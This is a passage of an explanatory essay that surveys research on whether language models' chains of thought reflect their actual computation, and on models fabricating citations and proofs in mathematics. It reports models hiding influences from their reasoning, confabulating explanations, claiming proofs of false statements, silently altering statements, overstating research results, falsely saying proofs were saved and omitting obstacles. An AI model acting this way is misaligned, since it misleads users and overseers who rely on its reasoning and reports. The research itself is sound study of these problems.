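Writing "Stevie Wonder" in a chain of thought should have a similar effect, because the name goes back into the network at the first layer. The content of the text can therefore matter as well as its length. The two-step recall is also evidence of intermediate steps inside the model, like the step from Dallas to Texas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Training on the wrong working

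Subbarao Kambhampati's group tested whether the content of the text matters by training models on steps written for a different problem. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) used mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a computer search through it, and a correct path. The search method, A*, scores each cell by adding the distance travelled so far to the number of rows and columns between the cell and the goal, then explores the cell with the lowest total. A program can check every line of such a record, which is practically impossible for pages of ordinary English.

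The researchers trained one model on the correct records and another on the same mazes with the records shuffled, so that each maze came with the search record from a different maze. They trained a third model on mazes and paths alone. They then gave the first two some reinforcement learning, rewarding only the path.

| Search records in training | Correct paths | Correct paths after reinforcement learning |
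|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | – |
| From the right maze | 79.9% | 89.6% |
| From a different maze | 83.3% | 99.5% |

The model trained on shuffled records did slightly better than the one trained on correct records, although none of its correct paths came with a valid record. Training on a mixture of both kinds gave lower accuracy than training on either alone. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the records help by being consistent, whether or not they are correct.

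Reinforcement learning didn't reliably improve the records either. In a version of the experiment with cave-like mazes, a model trained on correct records went from 56% to 89% accuracy after reinforcement learning, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid record fell from 81% to 43%.

This is strong evidence that a model can write plausible working and reach the right answer without relying on that working. The shuffled records may have helped for the same reason as the dots, by giving the model more room to compute. But the experiment doesn't show that the model trained on correct records ignored them, because the two models may have learned different methods.

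The models in the main experiment had about 380 million parameters and were trained only on mazes. The group reports largely similar results from fine-tuning Qwen3 8B, a general language model that is also small by current standards.

### Steps that make no difference

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much individual steps matter in the chains of much larger models. The researchers, at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, slightly changed the numbers in one step, cut the chain off there and made the model answer at once. They recorded how much this changed the probability of the model's original answer. They did this with the earlier steps intact, to see whether the step was necessary, and again with the earlier steps altered too, to see whether the step could lead to the answer without their support. If the two changes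 in probability are *a* and *b*, the step's score is

(|*a*| + |*b*|)/2.

Suppose changing a step lowers the probability of the answer from 90.0% to 89.6% in the first test and from 40.0% to 39.6% in the second. The step's score is then 0.004. The researchers call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less.

On MATH, a standard set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative by this measure. The figure was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Removing the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps largely preserved its accuracy, but removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

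A low score doesn't always mean that a step is decorative. If the same sum appears on three lines, changing one of them may have no effect because the model can read it from the others. People also repeat figures in their working. But some of the steps scored as decorative were checks, and repetition is a less convincing explanation for those. In one example, the researchers altered the earlier numbers and left a correct check in place, and the model still gave the wrong answer that the altered numbers led to. Words such as "let me verify" are therefore weak evidence that a model is verifying anything.

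How much a model relies on its written reasoning also depends on how hard the problem is. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, planted an error in one step of its reasoning, removed everything after that step and made the model continue. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B, a small, older Google model.

| Questions | Usual accuracy | Wrong answers after a planted error |
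|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Differences in the kinds of planted error between the sets do not explain the pattern, since numerical errors led to wrong answers 3.9% of the time in school mathematics and 64.5% of the time in a harder set of arithmetic problems. The pattern also held for Llama-3.1-8B. In a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, planted errors led to wrong answers less often, and the difference between easy and hard tasks was smaller.

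So these models could often answer easy questions whatever the text said, but they depended on it for hard ones. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two other studies that also found that chains of thought tend to be faithful when a model needs them to do well. This suggests that a model relies more on its chain of thought for an Olympiad proof than for a school sum, although nobody has published this test on models and problems of that level.

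A model that gets the right answer despite a planted error may have ignored its written reasoning, or it may have read the bad step and rejected it, as a good reasoner should. Jia and Mu tried to separate the two cases with an AI judge, but the share of these recoveries that it classed as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the judge's instructions.

### Influences the text leaves out

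A chain of thought can also fail to mention something that affected the answer. In 2025 Anthropic tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions twice, first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that an expert favoured a particular option. When a model switched to the option in the hint, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

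Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases a model switched to that answer, and it acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size. Models acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when it supposedly came from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of the time when it was a claim that they had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation.

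DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, almost twice Anthropic's figure for the same model. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for what counts as an acknowledgement. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports a third figure for R1, 59%, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Reasoning training therefore seems to improve faithfulness, but a percentage from one of these tests is weak evidence of how faithful a model is in general.

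Omissions are still common in newer and larger models. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. They gave each model signs of a user's opinions before asking a question, such as one about a county's vote on resettling refugees. When the answer followed those opinions, they checked whether the chain of thought included an explicit decision to tailor the answer. For every model, such a decision appeared less often when the information came from a tool, such as an email search, than when the same words were in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

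A model's chain of thought can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted anything in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for cases where models gave the same answer to two questions that should have opposite answers, and justified it with different arguments. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped. At least one of those arguments must be a rationalisation. Reasoning models did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

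These omissions resemble those of the shoppers who never mentioned the position of the stockings. The omissions show that the text is an incomplete account of what influenced the answer, but the steps it does contain may still have helped produce that answer.

### Adding 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another computed the last digit, which must be 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. The model combined the two results and answered 95.

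When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, which is the method children learn at school. The researchers found no sign of this method in the computation that produced the answer.

The model added correctly and had good grounds for its answer, since an estimate of the size and an exact last digit are together enough to pick out 95. Its explanation was a confabulation, because it described steps the model had not taken and there is no sign that it meant to deceive. The researchers think the model learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain addition from text in which people describe carrying the 1, and it learned to add by whatever method improved its predictions. Nothing in that training required the explanation to match the method.

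So a model's explanation can be false even when its computation is sound and its answer is correct. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes another method that schools don't teach. It found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by a kind of rotation, much as you can add hours by turning a clock hand.

Claude gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation was not a chain of thought. The same researchers also examined the model's chains of thought and found that only some of them reflected how it reached its answer. When one problem required the square root of 0.64, the model computed it. Another required the cosine of 23,423, which the model could not work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had no calculator and was apparently guessing.

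In a third case, the user said they had worked out the cosine problem by hand and got 4. The model's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the chain of thought led to that answer instead. All three chains looked like ordinary working, and the researchers could tell them apart only by looking inside the network.

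### Working or a report of it

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) accept that a chain of thought helps the model but argue that people should not treat it as showing how the model thinks. They mention a study in which adding a chain of thought, or a summary of one, to an answer made people trust the answer more, even when it was wrong. They also argue that a model that writes "aha" has not had a sudden realisation, because the only change before the next token is that the text now includes that word.

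They are right that the word "aha" proves nothing. But the experiments with dots show that the network also computes values that later tokens use but that never appear in the text. So a model could reach an important result internally at some point in its chain of thought, though we would have to look inside the network to know whether "aha" marked that point.

Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, has a different reason for doubt. He told Quanta Magazine that reinforcement learning probably doesn't encourage faithful chains of thought. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model gets the same reward for a correct answer whether its account of the steps is accurate or misleading. The maze experiments support his view, because the same kind of reward improved the paths but sometimes made the records less valid.

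Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI sees the chain of thought as the place where the model reasons, much as a person would. Kambhampati finds this implausible. He told Quanta Magazine that describing one's reasoning step by step before giving a solution is much harder for a language model than guessing the solution. That would be a good objection if the text described reasoning happening elsewhere. But the text may be part of the reasoning, just as the figures someone writes down during long multiplication store the partial results needed for the next step. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites a similar proposal, that a chain of thought may be best understood as an "externalized computational state".

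The evidence seems to show that a model's notes can be essential to solving a hard problem and still contain steps that do nothing, leave out a hint that mattered, or include a number the model got by working backwards from an answer. So Bubeck is probably right that some of the reasoning happens in the text, but the evidence doesn't fully support his comparison with a person. Kambhampati is right that readers shouldn't trust an answer because the text above it sounds thoughtful.

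OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic withhold their models' raw chains of thought, so users see only the answer and sometimes a summary, which can leave out much of what the chain contains. By a rough keyword count, the open models in Young's study acknowledged hints about 87.5% of the time in their chains of thought but only 28.6% in their final answers. Most independent experiments use open models because researchers outside these companies can't change a line in the chain of thought behind, for example, one of the companies' Olympiad proofs and see whether the proof changes.

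## Do models make things up inside their own proofs and research?

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) gave an early look at models reasoning and making things up in the same proofs. It tested eleven reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each model tried every problem four times, and experienced Olympiad competitors marked the proofs. The best model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 from May 2025, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Seven of the eleven averaged two points or less.

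Leading models of the time already matched top students in contests that ask only for a final answer. Problem 5 helps explain the difference. It asks for which positive whole numbers *k* the expression

(1/(*n* + 1)) × (C(*n*, 0)ᵏ + C(*n*, 1)ᵏ + … + C(*n*, *n*)ᵏ)

is a whole number for every positive *n*, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things from *n*. When *n* = 2, the sum in brackets is 1 + 2ᵏ + 1, which is divisible by 3 only if *k* is even. A few more cases suggest that every even *k* works, and that is the right answer. But a proof has to cover every *n*, and no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of seven on this problem.

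Petrov and colleagues found that models often treated a pattern in small cases as if it held in general. The models also called crucial steps "trivial" without justifying them. One model, QwQ, worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition and then gave its final answer as just 2. The researchers blame training that rewards a single boxed final answer.

The models almost always wrote that they had solved the problem. The notable exceptions were two attempts in which o3 wrote that it could not give a rigorous solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro also made up sources, mostly on problems it had trouble solving. In all four of its attempts at Problem 6, it cited works that the researchers could not find.

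Models soon became much better at writing proofs. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*, a paper on the MathArena tests by Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026). But every Olympiad problem has a solution, so a high score doesn't measure what a model does when no proof exists.

### Requests to prove false statements

Researchers can test this by asking a model to prove something false. If the model claims to have a proof, they know it is wrong without having to find the mistake. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) did this with problems from 2025 competitions. GPT-5-mini was given each problem with its solution and wrote a false but plausible version. An IMO medallist then improved or discarded these versions, leaving 501 problems. For example, one USA Olympiad problem asks for a proof that a certain kind of polynomial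 has a nonreal root, and the altered version asks for a proof that it has none.

GPT-5 did best of the eleven models but still gave "proofs" of 28.5% of the false statements. The figure was 33.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 70.1% for DeepSeek V3.1, which did worst.

The researchers also gave each model the original problems. Among those that required a proof, GPT-5 accepted 47% of the false versions of problems it had failed to solve and 21% of the false versions of problems it had solved. An AI judge decided which originals each model had solved, so the split is approximate. Even so, GPT-5 could apparently prove a theorem in one conversation and claim to prove a false version of it in another.

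Petrov and colleagues call this sycophancy, meaning that the model goes along with what the user seems to believe. Their evidence is that a small model, Qwen3-4B, tried to disprove the false statements in 97.7% of cases when asked to. That shows the model follows instructions, but not that it could identify which side was true, since a model that couldn't might also argue for whichever side the user requested.

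MathArena's BrokenArXiv test does the same with research mathematics. At first, Dekoninck and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro take a true result from a recent paper's abstract and write a version that contradicted it. One result concerns a game on a network with a lit bulb at every point. Pressing a point switches its bulb and those of its neighbours. The network is "extremal" if the only way to turn off all the bulbs is to press every point.

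Under the true theorem, a network is extremal exactly when every point has an even number of links and the network has an odd number of matchings. A matching is a set of links that share no points. The altered version counts only *perfect* matchings, which reach every point.

A square refutes the altered version. Pressing all four corners switches each bulb three times, which turns them all off, and no other choice of corners works. The square has seven matchings: the empty one, four with a single side, and two with a pair of opposite sides. The true theorem therefore correctly implies that the square is extremal. But only two of the matchings are perfect, so the altered version wrongly implies that it isn't.

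Most models found this counterexample. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised in only one of four attempts that the statement was false. In another it claimed to have proved the statement, and in the other two it corrected the statement without saying so and proved the corrected version.

Every model failed on a question about convex sets. The task was to prove that a certain statement is equivalent to a particular axiom in every dimension from two upwards, but the equivalence is true in two dimensions and false in three. In one attempt, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it would focus on two dimensions because the result "trivially embeds" into higher ones. This false step, presented as obvious, is both a hallucination and bad reasoning.

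In August 2026 the researchers made the test harder. Most of the false statements are now conjectures or predictions that a new paper has refuted, so a model can't reject them by recalling the literature alone. A response gets 0 points for claiming to prove the false statement, 1 for proving a different statement without saying so, 2 for admitting that it changed the statement or that its proof is incomplete, and 3 for saying that the statement is false. A model that always gave up would therefore score 66.7%.

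| Model | August 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 86.3% | 82.7% | 80.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.4% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.3% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.2% | 49.7% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 46.7% | 49.7% | 49.7% |

These percentages are shares of the available points, not rates of false proofs, but they do set a lower limit on how many responses were bad. Gemini 4 Argon averaged 1.19 points per response in October, so at least 40% of its responses must have scored 0 or 1.

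This is surprising, because Argon has one of the lowest hallucination rates on Artificial Analysis' factual questions, at 4%. The two tests may have used different settings, but it seems that a model that rarely guesses at facts can still make things up in its proofs.

OpenAI's newest models rarely claim to have proved a false statement in this test. In August, GPT-6 Astra claimed no proofs in its 168 responses. It said that the statement was false in 77 of them and that it couldn't prove it in the other 91. In September, GPT-6.1 Sol claimed a proof in two of 106 responses. Given the corresponding true statements, it claimed a proof in 70 of 106, so it hadn't stopped claiming proofs altogether. The researchers don't report how many of those 70 proofs were correct.

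Both of GPT-6.1 Sol's false proofs were about the same statement. They relied on a well-known "theorem" from 1996 that the source paper had just disproved with a counterexample. The model had not made up this false premise, which mathematicians had published.

### A right answer with an invented source

MathArena also includes research questions that have a single final answer. One is to find the largest share of points you might have to remove from a network of one-way links to leave no loops, if each point has at most four links. The answer is 3/7, and finding it requires constructing a particular network of seven points. About 90% of attempts gave 2/5 instead, which comes from linking five points to one another.

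More than half of Gemini 3 Flash's responses included the claim that Speckenmeyer proved the 2/5 limit in 1988. Speckenmeyer worked on graphs in the 1980s, but not on this problem.

The correct responses contained inventions too. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro sometimes constructed the right network, but they also had to show that no other network is worse. Flash cited a 1989 article by Speckenmeyer that supposedly proved this. Pro cited an article that doesn't exist, with a title very similar to that of the paper the question came from. None of the correct responses gave a valid proof of this.

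This may be the clearest example of models both reasoning and hallucinating. They got the construction right, which a reader can check, and then cited made-up results for the part they couldn't prove. Gemini 2.5 Pro's invented citations on the Olympiad also appeared mainly when it was stuck. A false citation can therefore show which step of a proof the model couldn't justify, without giving reason to doubt every step before it.

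### False reports and omissions

Models also misdescribe their own work. In a 2026 test that required proofs in Lean, xAI's Grok 4.5 said it had saved proofs when it had not.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method of training AI as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models did real research, but their write-ups overstated the results.

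Models also sometimes leave out problems they ran into. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that in two of its tests these models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. So the models can often report obstacles, but they don't do so reliably without these instructions.

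Someone can check an invented fact, such as the 1989 article, or a false report, such as Grok's, against the literature or a record of the model's work. A model can mislead the reader just as badly by leaving something out. For example, it may list the tests that passed without mentioning that a missing file prevented the rest from running. This kind of omission isn't a hallucination, and it is harder to notice because every sentence may be true.

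Proofs can also leave out sources. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes an AI-generated proof that improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can be packed. The proof depends on an argument that it presents as new, although the argument had appeared in a 2016 paper. This is the reverse of an invented citation, because the proof omits a source that exists.

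It isn't clear that the model alone was responsible. According to *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), OpenAI says that an internal model produced the arguments for its results and that people prepared the manuscripts with a model's help.

### Models that check proofs

Developers often put a model in a loop to catch errors in its proofs. The model writes a proof, then the same model or another one checks it and lists any errors. The first model revises the proof, and the process repeats until the checker accepts it or the loop reaches a limit.

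The results of a loop depend on how accurately its checker marks the work, and in 2025 many models marked too generously. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own USA Olympiad proofs an average of 19.5 points out of 42, whereas the human markers in *Proof or Bluff?* gave them 0.9. A year later, GPT-5.4 marked three models' proofs almost exactly as people did, but other models were still too lenient. Claude Opus 4.6 gave its own proofs 58.9% of the marks, while people gave them 47.0%.

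A loop can help a great deal when it has a good checker. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, working in a loop designed for proofs, scored 86% on the 2025 Putnam, a very hard contest for university students. Official markers graded its work, and Dekoninck and colleagues say the score would have placed it among the top three human contestants.

Loops also help with research problems. Scientific American reports that a basic language model given an unsolved problem will either respond that it is too hard or make up a nonsensical solution or citation. In a 2026 test called First Proof, a team at ETH Zurich used a version of ChatGPT that could consult other models when it got stuck. According to Nature, this system solved six of the ten problems and did better than any other in the test.

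Checking helps less when the statement is false. Suppose a model's proofs of true statements are sound 40% of the time, and its checker accepts 95% of sound proofs and 20% of flawed ones. The share of accepted proofs that are sound is then

0.4 × 0.95 / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 76%,

nearly twice as high as without the checker. But every proof of a false statement is flawed. If the model gets three tries and the checker's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts one of them is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Persistence improves the chance of proving a true theorem, but it also gives a bad proof more chances to get through.

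Dekoninck and colleagues tried up to two rounds of criticism and revision on the March 2026 version of BrokenArXiv. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 13.8% to 34.8%, but GLM 5.1's rose only from 12.1% to 12.5%. The models failed mainly because they kept trying to repair their proofs instead of questioning the statement they were trying to prove. Under the marking scheme used at the time, a model that always gave up would have scored 100%.

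In *BrokenMath*, a loop with a solver and a checker reduced Qwen3-4B's rate of false proofs from 55.5% to 43.1%. Also telling both to watch for this kind of mistake reduced the rate to 32.1%.

### What Lean guarantees

It is much harder to get a flawed proof past Lean than past a model. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that the formal statement follows from the axioms, and noze points out that it makes no difference who wrote the proof. The kernel won't accept a step because the model calls it trivial, or a citation of a theorem that doesn't exist, unless someone adds that theorem as an axiom.

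Lean doesn't check that the formal statement means the same as the claim in words. For example, Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If a translator left out the word "primes", the formal version would say only that every such number is the sum of two whole numbers. Lean would accept a one-line proof of this, since any number *n* is 1 + (*n* − 1), but that wouldn't help prove Goldbach's conjecture.

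*FaithSieve* (2026) lists other ways for a translation to go wrong, such as adding a condition, reversing an implication or changing "for every" to "there is". Even careful people make these mistakes. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) translated theorems from 50 papers by hand and reviewed the results. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then looked for errors and found mistakes in the translations for 11 of the papers. In seven other papers, they found that the original theorem was false because it was missing an assumption, usually a trivial one. So the models were useful for checking the meaning of statements as well as proofs.

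Software can stop a model from changing a statement after someone has approved it, and MathArena uses a tool called Comparator for this. Approving the statement is harder to automate. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes a system that matches papers to Lean code. The system uses ordinary programs for most checks but relies on a language model to judge whether two statements mean the same thing.

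A translation can also preserve the theorem but change the argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen examine this problem in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in their October 2026 paper, *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. According to *ProofVMM* (2026), they found that the Lean version changes the written paper's assumptions about derivatives.

*A new study reveals that AI can produce computer-verified mathematical proofs* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) describes two of the researchers' experiments. In the first, the researchers gave a ChatGPT model a true statement with a faulty proof and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The model silently replaced the faulty argument with a valid one, and Lean accepted it. In the second, the written proof was correct, but the model still translated it into a different argument. Hetzscholdt credits the article to ChatGPT-6, so its details are less certain than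 those in *ProofVMM*.

If that account is right, the first experiment shows how a Lean proof can mislead readers about a written proof. The theorem was true and the Lean proof was valid, but someone who saw that Lean had accepted it might assume the written proof was also sound. The model did not mention the repair, an omission much like the silent repairs in BrokenArXiv.

Bastounis and colleagues also proved that no program can always tell whether a translation has preserved the meaning. Their proof uses the result that no program can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients (such as *x*² − 2*y*² = 1), whether it has a solution in whole numbers. In simplified form, suppose a program could always tell whether two descriptions mean the same thing. It could then compare "a solution to this equation" with "a number that is both odd and even". No number fits the second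 description, so the two would match only if the equation had no solutions. The program could therefore decide whether any such equation has a solution, which the earlier result rules out.

This rules out a method that works in every case, but people can still check a particular statement. Checking is easiest when the statement is short and uses standard definitions, as with the Riemann hypothesis, whose formal version experts had vetted before Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026. Checking that a long written proof matches its Lean version takes far more work, because any intermediate claim could have changed.

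Some claims in a paper aren't part of the formal proof. *A Human Audit* notes that someone still has to examine the informal account and its claims about the history of the problem. For example, Lean could confirm every step of the proof about packing balls without revealing that its main argument came from a 2016 paper.
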